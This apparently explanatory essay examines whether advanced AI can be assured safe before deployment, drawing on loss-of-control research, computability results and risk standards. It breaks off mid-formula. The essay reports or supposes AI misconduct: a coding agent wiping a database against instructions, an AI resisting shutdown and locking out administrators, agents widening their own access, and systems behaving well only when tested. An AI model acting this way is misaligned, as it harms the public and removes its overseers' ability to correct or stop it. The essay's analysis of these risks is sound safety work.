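# Assuring the safety of highly advanced AI before deployment, and the options when it cannot be assured

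## What it means to assure the safety of an AI system in advance

Assurance in advance, or ex ante assurance, is justified confidence, reached before an AI system goes into real use, that the system will stay within a stated level of risk. Aviation authorities look for something similar before they let a new aircraft carry passengers. For the most advanced AI systems, the hardest questions concern loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system and the resulting serious harm is hard or impossible to end. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can give such assurance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a research report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that nobody can do so in any meaningful way and asks what a society should do in that case.

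### How developers make and release a model

The systems at issue are general-purpose, so the same one may write text, write code and operate a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how companies build them. In pre-training, developers feed billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the model's "weights", which are the strengths of the connections between the units. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding outputs they want and penalising outputs they do not. They alternate this with tests until the results meet their specification. They then build software around the model, such as tools it can operate and filters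 that block harmful output. Finally, they deploy the system. Deployment is external if customers or the public use the system and internal if only the company that built it does.

In an ordinary control program, an engineer can find the instruction that opens a circuit breaker and check the conditions under which it runs. A trained model's behaviour comes from its weights, which contain no such instruction, and its developers cannot fully predict what behaviour the training has produced. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin always lay in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training, so researchers could not tell from the agent's good scores which of the two it had learned.

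### What counts as loss of control

Stix and colleagues found the existing definitions of loss of control too varied to act on, so they worked from scenarios. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and kept the 12 concrete enough for them to estimate the financial cost of the outcome. They sorted these by severity (how many people are harmed, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), which led them to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

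A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. In 2025, for instance, a coding agent wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. The upper limit of this category is a loss of about $1.4 billion, a figure Stix and colleagues took from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.

Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In a fictional scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, a cybersecurity AI embedded across the economy treats every attempt to shut it down as an attack and locks out its human administrators. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people get the systems offline only slowly and at great expense. Stix and colleagues put the cost at roughly $13 trillion, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a range from about $1.3 trillion to $25 trillion.

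Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and its main case is human extinction. In the forecast *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, an AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Of the 12 scenarios with a dollar estimate, eight are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues conclude from this that "loss of control" should cover only the bounded and strict degrees, which are more serious than deviations. The inference is a little weak, since people who write scenarios about AI tend to pick dramatic ones. Severity and persistence are also less separate than they look, because the same dollar estimate is used to measure both. But the usage is convenient because it distinguishes a wiped database from a paralysed country, while allowing that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

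Official definitions of loss of control differ most on whether people can regain it. Bengio and colleagues' definition requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition of their report instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. The definition in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code for AI companies, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no condition about whether they can regain it.

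Read literally, the EU wording would cover the wiped database, since the user had failed to direct the agent reliably. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this, because the Code lists loss of control among "systemic risks", which must significantly affect the EU market. The wording matters in practice because companies that sign the Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

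Other papers disagree about how broadly to define loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrower definition because it leaves only catastrophic cases, and bases its emergency response plan on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) starts from the observation that all complex systems constantly lose control of some of their parts. Its aim is therefore to arrange human institutions so that they can absorb a partial loss and rebuild.

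Experts disagree widely about how likely the grave cases are, and some find them implausible. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. Agents at that time could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. By the end of the year the strongest agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the judgement may be out of date.

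### An AI agent on the electricity grid

An example makes the Playbook's other terms easier to follow. Suppose a company that runs a regional electricity grid installs an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In the first year, the agent has read-only access. It uses meter readings and weather data to forecast demand and draft advice, and a human operator decides what to do. In the second year, the company is pleased with the forecasts and lets the agent raise and lower the output of power stations, and cut off customers to keep the grid balanced, without asking anyone first.

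The model inside the agent may be exactly the same in both years, but its surroundings have changed. Stix and colleagues describe these surroundings under three headings. The deployment context is what the system is used for and where, which here is forecasting in a grid control room and later switching in the same room. Affordances are what the system is technically able to reach, such as the data feeds or the control network. Permissions are the actions that its operators authorise. If the company connects the agent to the control network but authorises it only to read, the agent has an affordance without the matching permission. It can also have a permission it is unable to use, if the company authorises switching but never connects the agent to the network. Bengio and colleagues use a very similar trio (criticality, access and permissions) and name energy grids as a critical environment.

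A state of vulnerability exists when an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, access and authority to cause loss of control if something goes wrong. Nothing needs to have gone wrong yet. Stix and colleagues compare it to sitting on a powder keg. The grid company may choose to enter this state in the second year, if the agent is capable enough and its reach is wide enough. Even with only read access, a very capable agent might get more access by exploiting a flaw in the company's software or persuading an operator to widen its permissions, so restricting it to read access reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it.

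The catalyst is the fault that turns a state of vulnerability into loss of control, and the Playbook describes two kinds. One is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In another of Kalra and Boudreaux's scenarios, utilities hand much of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be optimising for the wrong target. Blackouts grow longer, and some of the systems end up blocking human intervention. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost at a little over $2 trillion, assuming that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the EU and the US goes unmet for three months.

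The other sort is a pure malfunction, which does not come from wrong goals. Users of the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 found a harmless example. When they asked what a certain odd string of letters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". The string was so rare that the model had never learned to use it. On the grid, an unusual combination of sensor readings might similarly produce a senseless command to a power station. Much of the Playbook's pessimism comes from the difficulty of ruling out such faults beforehand.

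Stix and colleagues seem too quick to call loss of control implausible without one of the two catalysts. Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, and the *Singapore Consensus* lists deliberate decisions to release highly agentic systems among the possible causes. An agent that does what a saboteur wants is working as intended, yet the Playbook treats misuse as one way a malfunction could arise and leaves the details aside.

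### Four claims that pass for assurance

Before the second year begins, somebody at the grid company will ask whether the agent is safe. A "yes" could mean any of the following:

- The agent will never cause loss of control.
- The agent is unlikely to cause loss of control within a stated period.
- The agent is safe in a stated setting.
- Nobody has found a problem with the agent yet.

"Never" is by far the most demanding standard. It covers the agent's whole working life and every change the company makes to the agent's duties, and it allows no catalyst of either sort whenever the agent could do grave harm. Stix and colleagues mostly have this standard in mind. They call every deployment "a roll of the dice" unless the probability of a catalyst is zero.

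A claim that disaster is unlikely is of little use to the company unless it gives a probability and a period. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand every year, it comes to about 3 per cent over thirty years. A regulator might accept the yearly figure but reject the thirty-year one, although both describe the same agent.

A claim that a system is safe in a particular setting holds only while that setting stays the same. The company may have excellent grounds for calling the agent safe with read access, but those grounds no longer apply once it gives the agent authority to act. The change may also be less visible, for instance when the developer replaces the underlying model with a more capable one. Stix and colleagues emphasize that each change in a system's abilities or surroundings alters the risk and reopens the question of whether the system is safe. In practice, a useful safety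 claim would specify a setting, a probability and a period. The usual form for making such a claim is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

When nobody has found a problem, how much that tells us depends on how hard people looked. Suppose the company runs the agent on trial for a thousand days without incident. A fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring each day would be missed by more than a third of trials that long. A long, clean record under realistic conditions may be good evidence, but it becomes assurance only with an argument for why it should hold in the years ahead. The summary accompanying Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) states explicitly that assurance has to come beforehand and that an absence of incidents cannot substitute for it.

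So "assurance" could reasonably mean any of the claims except the last. The choice greatly affects the argument, because someone can agree with Stix and colleagues that "never" is unattainable and still believe that a company could show the risk to be very small for a given agent with given permissions over a given year.

### The three responses and who must choose

If nobody can provide the assurance a case requires, the Playbook lists three options. A society can avoid the state of vulnerability by not giving highly capable systems the reach and authority that would make a fault catastrophic. It can decline to deploy a particular system when loss of control seems realistic. Or it can deploy the system and contain it indefinitely behind layered safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster. Stix and colleagues call the resulting condition "suspended loss of control", meaning that loss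 of control remains possible but has not yet happened.

For the grid company, these options would mean limiting every such agent to reading data and giving advice, leaving this one switched off, or giving it authority under constant monitoring, with hard limits on what it can switch and a manual override that doesn't depend on it. Stix and colleagues would prefer the first option, but they doubt it will last because economic and strategic pressure favours giving capable systems more to do. They also think it is hard or impossible to tell beforehand which deployments to refuse, as the second option requires. They therefore lean towards the third, containment, though they are not optimistic about it either.

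The choice falls to several parties with different powers. Developers decide what to train and whether to release it. Deployers, such as the grid company, decide what a system may access and do. Governments can forbid some uses, set the proof required for others, and prepare for emergencies. A single utility can limit its own agent to read access, but it cannot keep a country out of the vulnerable state if neighbouring utilities choose otherwise, so staying out of that state depends on governments more than the other responses do. It may depend on several governments, since a strict loss of control could begin in one country and would reach them all. When a company uses a new system only internally, it is both developer and deployer, and outsiders may have no say.

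## The case that safety cannot be assured in advance

The three responses are necessary only if nobody can assure safety in advance. Stix and colleagues argue in their third chapter that nobody can. They consider what could happen once a state of vulnerability exists and try to rule out the reassuring answers, but they offer no measurements or probability estimates. Computer scientists have a separate argument, which starts from a theorem about what any program can work out about other programs. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has used results of this kind to argue for a much broader thesis, that nobody can fully control advanced AI.

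### The Playbook's argument

Suppose the grid company's agent already has authority to switch power stations and is capable enough that a fault could be catastrophic. Stix and colleagues argue that this state of vulnerability will lead to loss of control unless the agent stays free of both misalignment and pure malfunction from the day it starts work until the company retires it. They allow that researchers may one day solve misalignment, but even then the agent would have to work perfectly for years, which they consider highly improbable.

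A separate and probably stronger argument is that even if an agent will run faultlessly until it is retired, nobody could show this on the first day, because malfunctions are often "unknown unknowns" until they happen. Engineers can test for faults they have imagined, but to give assurance they would need a positive case that no other faults exist.

The Playbook gives the example of SolidGoldMagikarp, an odd string that led GPT-2 and GPT-3 to explain the word "distribute". In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) report that it is one of a set of strange tokens (the chunks in which a language model reads text) that caused a "previously undocumented failure mode". They also found that many of these tokens made GPT-3 vary its answers at a setting that should give the same answer every time. GPT-3 had been in use for more than two years by then, and a test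 for known faults would not have found this one.

By 14 February 2023 the fault appeared to be fixed in ChatGPT, although the odd behaviour persisted in some other OpenAI models. Nobody had foreseen the fault, but researchers and developers can now check for it by analysing a model and its vocabulary to look for badly trained tokens.

Any assurance would also go out of date. Stix and colleagues describe society returning to the original fork whenever the system or its setting changes. Given so much uncertainty, they apply the precautionary principle, the rule that people should guard against a grave harm before there is proof it will happen. They conclude that society should assume it is on the unsafe branch, where loss of control either happens at once or is "suspended" until later.

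### Does a risk above zero mean disaster in the end?

This argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody can rule out a catalyst" to "a catalyst will come". Stix and colleagues write that most pathways in their diagram end in loss of control, but the number of pathways has no bearing on how likely each one is.

People have made much the same argument about nuclear war. In 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), an essay by Joseph Nye of Harvard, explains the reasoning with coin flips. The chance of heads is 50 per cent on one flip, but the chance of at least one head in ten flips is 99.9 per cent. On this view, even a small yearly risk of nuclear war will lead to one eventually.

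Whether that is right depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that a failure happens in a given period if it has not happened before. Call the rate h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. The chance of getting through the first n years is then

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

As n grows, this product either shrinks to zero, which makes eventual failure certain, or levels off at a positive number. For small rates, 1 − h is very nearly e⁻ʰ, so the product is roughly e raised to minus the sum of the rates. If every rate is below 1, lasting safety therefore has a positive probability exactly when the rates have a finite sum. The sum can be finite even if no rate ever reaches zero, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

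| Hazard rate | Chance of failure within 100 years | Chance of failure ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | about 9.5% | 100% |
| 1% every year | about 63% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%…) | about 5% | 100% |
| 1% at first, falling by a fifth every year | about 5% | about 5% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | about 2% | about 2% |

If the annual risk of failure is constant, Snow's reasoning holds, although the wait may be long. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, a half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, failure is still certain eventually, but the chance of it happening within a million years is only about 13 per cent. "Eventually" is therefore little help in planning for the next few decades. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on nuclear risk, Hellman refuses to use the phrase "the probability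 of a nuclear war" without specifying a period of time.

The case in which the rate falls by a fifth every year comes from Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb, whom Nye quotes. Nye objects to the coin comparison because flips are independent, whereas one year's events change the next year's odds. He thinks nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962. The formula above doesn't require independence, since each rate is already conditional on nothing having gone wrong so far. But Nye's objection counts against assuming that the rate stays constant, and without that assumption the certainty no longer follows.

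It is hard to know which pattern would fit AI. Developers fix the faults they find, as with the odd tokens, which lowers the rate. But they also keep building more capable systems, and companies give those systems more to do. The number of systems matters too. If a hundred independent systems each had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing loss of control this year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9.5 per cent, the same as for one such system over a century.

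The Playbook's point about change is the best reason to doubt that the rates have a finite total. If every new model or widened permission added at least some fixed minimum of risk, the total would grow without limit. But not every change adds risk. The grid company can withdraw the agent's switching authority, and the Playbook's advice on limiting affordances and permissions assumes that such changes help. So whether a vulnerable society loses control "eventually" depends on how quickly people learn to reduce the risk compared with how quickly they add to it, which no branching diagram can show.

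### How bad must a malfunction be?

Stix and colleagues require a safe system to be free of any pure malfunction, which seems far too strict. Complex systems often malfunction without disaster, and the SolidGoldMagikarp glitch was mostly a curiosity. If the grid agent misreads a sensor and cuts off one street, an operator can restore power within the hour. A malfunction leads to loss of control only if it is severe and people fail to recover from it in time.

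The confusion comes partly from the Playbook's definition of a state of vulnerability, in which a system has everything it needs to cause loss of control "once a catalyst materializes". Read strictly, this definition makes every catalyst disastrous. A minor malfunction therefore can't be a catalyst, and a system could have any number of minor malfunctions and remain on the safe branch.

The chance of a malfunction can be much higher than the chance of losing control. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent malfunctions ten times a year, that one malfunction in a thousand is severe enough to threaten control of the grid, and that operators fail to recover from one in ten of those. The yearly chance of loss of control is then about 0.1 per cent, even though the agent malfunctions almost every month. Safeguards that constrain the agent can lower this chance without preventing any malfunctions.

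Misalignment fits this calculation much less well. If a fault is random, how severe it is and whether the operators recover from it may be roughly independent. But a misaligned system might behave well until it had enough reach to do serious damage and then work against the people trying to stop it, so a severe fault and a failed recovery would tend to occur together. Stix and colleagues also worry that AI malfunctions could be correlated and large in scale. For instance, if every utility in a country used the same model, one flaw might appear in all their control rooms on the same day.

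### Can loss of control stay suspended for ever?

The precautionary step is reasonable as a rule for planning. A hospital keeps a backup generator without believing that the power will fail tonight. But assuming the worst is not evidence that it will happen, and Stix and colleagues sometimes write as though it were. The rule is also rather blunt. Nobody can prove that the chance of disaster is zero, whether a system's true risk is one in ten or one in ten million, so both systems would fail a test that required such proof.

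A different difficulty is that Stix and colleagues define suspended loss of control as a state in which the loss "will occur at a future point" but hasn't yet, and then recommend that society try to keep it in "perennial" suspension. Taken literally, this can't succeed, because a loss that is bound to happen can't be put off for ever. A world where safeguards did hold for ever wouldn't fit their definition of suspension. It wouldn't belong to the safe branch either, which they reserve for systems with no catalyst at all. The diagram seems to have no place for a fault that safeguards catch, even though that is the outcome they hope for.

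The simplest fix is to define "suspended" to mean that loss of control could happen but has not. Perennial suspension then becomes the coherent aim of keeping the hazard rate as low as possible for as long as the system runs. The drawback is that disaster is no longer inevitable by definition. It is still impossible to show on the first day that a trained system working in a complicated world has no unknown faults, so nobody can honestly promise the grid company that loss of control will never happen.

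The argument may be too mild in one respect. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their report because of its uncertain nature, so they do not consider people gradually handing over authority. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, from an active one, in which an AI system undermines it. If the grid operators accept the agent's advice for ten years because it is good, and by the end nobody remembers how to balance the grid by hand, they have lost much of their control without any misalignment or malfunction.

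### The argument from computability

The argument from computer science uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Many cases are easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would run for ever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would run for ever, so the procedure would be wrong about this program.

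Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem, and so cannot exist. Imagine a checker that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people. Now choose any program T and any input I, and build a new program that does the following:

1. Run T on I.
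2. When T has stopped, run a routine that harms people.

T runs in isolation, so T itself cannot hurt anybody. The new program goes on to the harmful routine if T stops, and only then, so it is harmful exactly when T stops. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on the new program to determine whether T stops. Since this works for every T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem.

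Alfonseca and colleagues then turn to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They assume that it could simulate any program and that its input would be as complex as the state of the world. They define containing it as blocking it whenever it would harm people and letting it act otherwise. This would require the impossible checker, so they conclude that no algorithm can contain every such machine.

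Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a short program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which was still an open problem when he wrote. He ran the program for a million steps without incident, but certifying that it will never perform the forbidden action would require proving the conjecture.

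### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that is right about all programs, but it does not show that any particular system is impossible to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this about the halting problem, and *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on cryptography, also distinguishes a guarantee across all inputs from solving a single case.

Even when no general method can solve every case of a problem, people can still solve particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate the difficulty of assuring AI safety in advance. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as possible, for its size, before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, about 40 tiny programs with five internal states were still unresolved, but an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all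 of them in 2024. Larger programs will need more and more work, without limit, and some may never be resolved.

The title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* is also stronger than the proof. Under the paper's definition, a containment method must let the machine act whenever it is harmless. An operator who blocks all harmful actions and many harmless ones has therefore not contained the machine, even though the public is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. They note that people already run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident enough for practical purposes. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about such machines that doesn't follow from the theorem.

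In the proof, harm is also a known routine, and the only question is whether the program reaches it. On a real grid, the same command to a power station may be harmless one day and disastrous the next. To check the agent, engineers would first have to describe which outcomes count as harm and how the grid would respond to each command. For a real AI system, this may be a more serious obstacle than the halting problem.

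### Accepting only systems that pass

A checker can go wrong by passing a harmful program or by rejecting a safe one. Designers who mainly fear the first mistake can use a sound check, meaning one that never passes a harmful program, and accept that it will also reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle points to a working example, the verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe.

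Any sound set of rules for certifying safety will fail to clear some safe programs. For any such set, Pérez-Acle constructs an example about as long as the rules. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. Sound rules never issue that certificate, because the program would then perform the forbidden action. The program therefore never acts and is safe, but the rules cannot clear it.

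How much this matters depends on whether such programs turn up in practice. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found about 1.6 per cent of them unsafe. Running them for 128 steps exposed every unsafe program he could identify by other means. He also checked all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and sound methods classified 98.2 per cent of them as safe or unsafe without error. He concludes that the obstruction is rare among ordinary programs but certain among programs written to defeat the checker. These results are hard to apply to AI, since a trained neural network is nothing like a random program of a few lines. A misaligned system that understood how its developers were checking it might also be closer to a program written to defeat the checker than to an ordinary one.

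Undecidability does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A program with limited memory can be in only so many states, and if it has gone through all of them without misbehaving, it never will. But m bits of memory allow 2ᵐ states, which is far too many to check one by one in practice. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, for some programs, do roughly as much work as running through all of those states. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that checking is intractable in the worst case even if the checker tolerates some error.

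### Machines built to halt

If no general method can check arbitrary AI systems, developers could build systems that are easier to check, as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that the impossibility result applies to checking arbitrary systems. Developers could instead start from a finite set of components with a proven property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. They could produce infinitely many systems this way, all with that property.

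Melo and colleagues focus mainly on halting. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input and then stops, so in principle one could try every input and check every output, but there are far too many inputs to do this in practice. A prompt of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with more than 4,800 digits. They therefore suggest a more practical alternative, a filter in which a "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that the system as a whole never produces an output the judge rejects.

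The guarantee depends on how well the judge is defined, which Melo and colleagues say is the main difficulty. They also recognise that an AI agent runs a model in a loop, so the agent might never stop even though each run of the model does. They propose a counter or similar mechanism that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. The grid company could comply by restarting its agent every night. But the company wants the grid balanced every day of the year, and commands issued over several weeks might together do damage that would not show up in any single run.

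Melo and colleagues present halting as a condition that makes questions about a system answerable in principle, not as a solution to alignment. They also want the number of possible states kept small enough for people to answer those questions in practice. It is unclear whether a system restricted in this way could do the work companies want from highly advanced AI. The question of how much developers can prove about AI systems is part of the case for assurance.

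In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that finiteness helps only with one fixed system at a time. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. This is a mathematical counterpart to the Playbook's claim that each change reopens the question. He also rejects having a second AI supervise the first, because any supervisor able to audit a general system would also be general and need auditing in turn. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have lasting certification.

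That conclusion seems to go further than the proof. This theorem, too, concerns a method that would work for every system and every rewrite, but developers need to certify only the version they propose to install next. If they can't, they can keep the old one. No theorem in the paper makes this rule impossible, though it would slow progress, perhaps greatly, and companies might not stick to it. The rule also assumes that the system cannot rewrite itself without permission, which is a large assumption for a very capable system.

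### Yampolskiy's thesis of uncontrollability

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that no method can give people full control over advanced AI. He writes that they can hope at most for "Safer AI", never AI that is 100 per cent safe. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects technology to reach it eventually. He grants that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is verifiable and fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between for later work. The grid agent would be one of these.

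In his main argument, Yampolskiy compares four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that a workout would do them good. Yampolskiy holds that people are exposed to their own bad orders under explicit control and have no say under delegated control. The two kinds in between trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

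He adds a paradox about explicit control. An AI system ordered to "Disobey!" cannot follow the order, because obeying it means disobeying and disobeying it means obeying. This has little to do with danger. No person could follow that order either, and a car that replied "I can't make sense of that" would not be out of control.

The trade-off between safety and control is more substantial, and is Yampolskiy's main addition to the other arguments, because it does not depend on the system being faulty. A superintelligence might work exactly as its designers intended and look after everybody well, yet still leave people with no real influence over their future. Yampolskiy notes that this loss of control need not be an existential catastrophe. It therefore falls partly outside the usual definitions of loss of control, which involve grave harm, and is closer to the gradual handover of authority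 that Stix and colleagues set aside.

Yampolskiy also argues from the burden of proof. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they spend years on it, and he says nobody has shown that controlling AI is possible even in principle. This is a fair complaint about research priorities, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't make it impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which one counterexample would refute. To strengthen his case, Yampolskiy collects impossibility results from control theory and other fields. Many of them, like the halting problem, rule out a perfect general solution but leave open partial solutions or solutions for particular cases.

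In an interview that *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises, Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without any bugs and keep it that way for a hundred years or more, with no second chance if they failed. The comparison is a bit misleading because perpetual motion would violate the laws of physics and a bug-free program would not, though nobody has yet kept a complex program free of bugs. Also, as with the pure malfunctions described in the Playbook, most bugs would not be disastrous.

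The most important premise concerns how much risk is tolerable. Yampolskiy believes that where human extinction is possible, partial safety is not safety, and anyone who agrees will find even a tiny hazard rate unacceptable. Others accept some risk. Nye writes of Garwin's 5 per cent chance of nuclear war for all time, "We can live moral lives with that probability." Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, accepts Yampolskiy's view that complete control is unattainable, but concludes that developers should stop pursuing it and aim for a small, non-zero error rate. A regulator could at least specify such a target for a given setting and period, and ask a company for evidence that its system meets it.

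## The case that enough assurance is possible

People who think useful assurance is possible mostly accept that nobody can prove an AI system will never cause loss of control, but they reply that no industry meets that standard. Running a nuclear power station always carries some risk of a radiological spill, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes, but regulators still license such stations. Regulators ask whether the risk is tolerable in a stated use. By that standard, a developer only has to show that a system's risk is low enough.

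### Tolerable risk

British safety law applies a version of this standard by requiring companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company may stop only when a further precaution would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. English judges set out the test in 1949, in a case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed.

The word "grossly" makes the test stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose the grid company could fit a device that limits how much power its agent can switch at once. The device costs £2 million and would prevent an expected £1 million of harm. An ordinary comparison would rule it out, but a cost of twice the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the company would have to fit it. If the device cost £500 million, the company could reasonably go without it.

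Regulators usually apply ALARP only between two limits. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a risk above the upper limit is unacceptable and one below the lower limit needs no further reduction. In between, the operator must take every reasonable precaution. Some standards are comparative instead, such as the requirement that a self-driving car be at least as safe as a human driver. The grid company might like a comparative standard, since human operators also make mistakes, but an AI could make the same mistake in forty control rooms at once, which a single human operator can't.

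ALARP seems less suited to the risk of human extinction. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a system has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but it doesn't seem to. If the harm is infinite, no precaution is too expensive, so the rule would require all of them, including leaving the system switched off. ALARP needs a finite harm, which makes it better suited to bounded loss of control. For example, the Playbook's three-month power shortage would cost a little over $2 trillion. A one in 10,000 chance of that each year amounts to an expected loss of about $200 million a year, so the rule would oblige a company to spend at least that much, and probably several times more, to remove the risk.

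Yampolskiy refuses to accept partial safety where extinction is possible, which rules out this standard. In an essay for the magazine Nautilus, he and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt add that people have only probabilistic confidence even in mathematicians' proofs and engineers' software. Together, these claims mean that no evidence could justify deploying a system that could cause extinction, and the essay calls for a pause. The position is consistent, but because it depends on the stakes, it is much more persuasive for a superintelligence that rewrites itself than for an agent that can black out one region.

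Two of the best-known pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, do not ask for proof of safety. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, they answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, adding that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle and that society may take justified risks. They object to the present danger because it is extreme, and compare it to a car heading for a cliff, whereas a small remaining risk would be more like a car with faulty seat belts. They therefore disagree with the defenders of assurance about how large the risk is. Good evidence of a low risk would in principle answer their objection, though they think nobody is anywhere near having it.

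### Proving safety within a model of the world

The most ambitious way to get such evidence is mathematical. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. It compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. As engineers came to understand the theory much better, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

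They think tests alone cannot produce the same confidence. People who search a model for dangerous behaviour may miss some of it. ChatGPT, for example, was evaluated for months before its release, but users got round its precautions within a day. A test result also applies to real use only if the conditions are similar enough. Conditions change over the years, and powerful AI is likely to change them too. A system that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

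Their alternative has three parts, which are easiest to see on the grid.

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would include the capacity of each power line, the demand for electricity and what every switching command does to both. It has to cover every effect that matters for safety. Where engineers are unsure, it should err on the pessimistic side, and it must allow for cases in which nobody knows the odds.
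- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. It might require that the agent never cut off a hospital, and that the chance of a region-wide blackout stay below some figure. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to settle the level of risk, ideally by collective deliberation.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check. At best the certificate is a proof covering every possible input. It can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation or, more weakly, an estimate of that limit which improves with more computing.

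For a probabilistic guarantee, the verifier would have to establish that

P(the system violates the specification, if the world follows model m) ≤ ε

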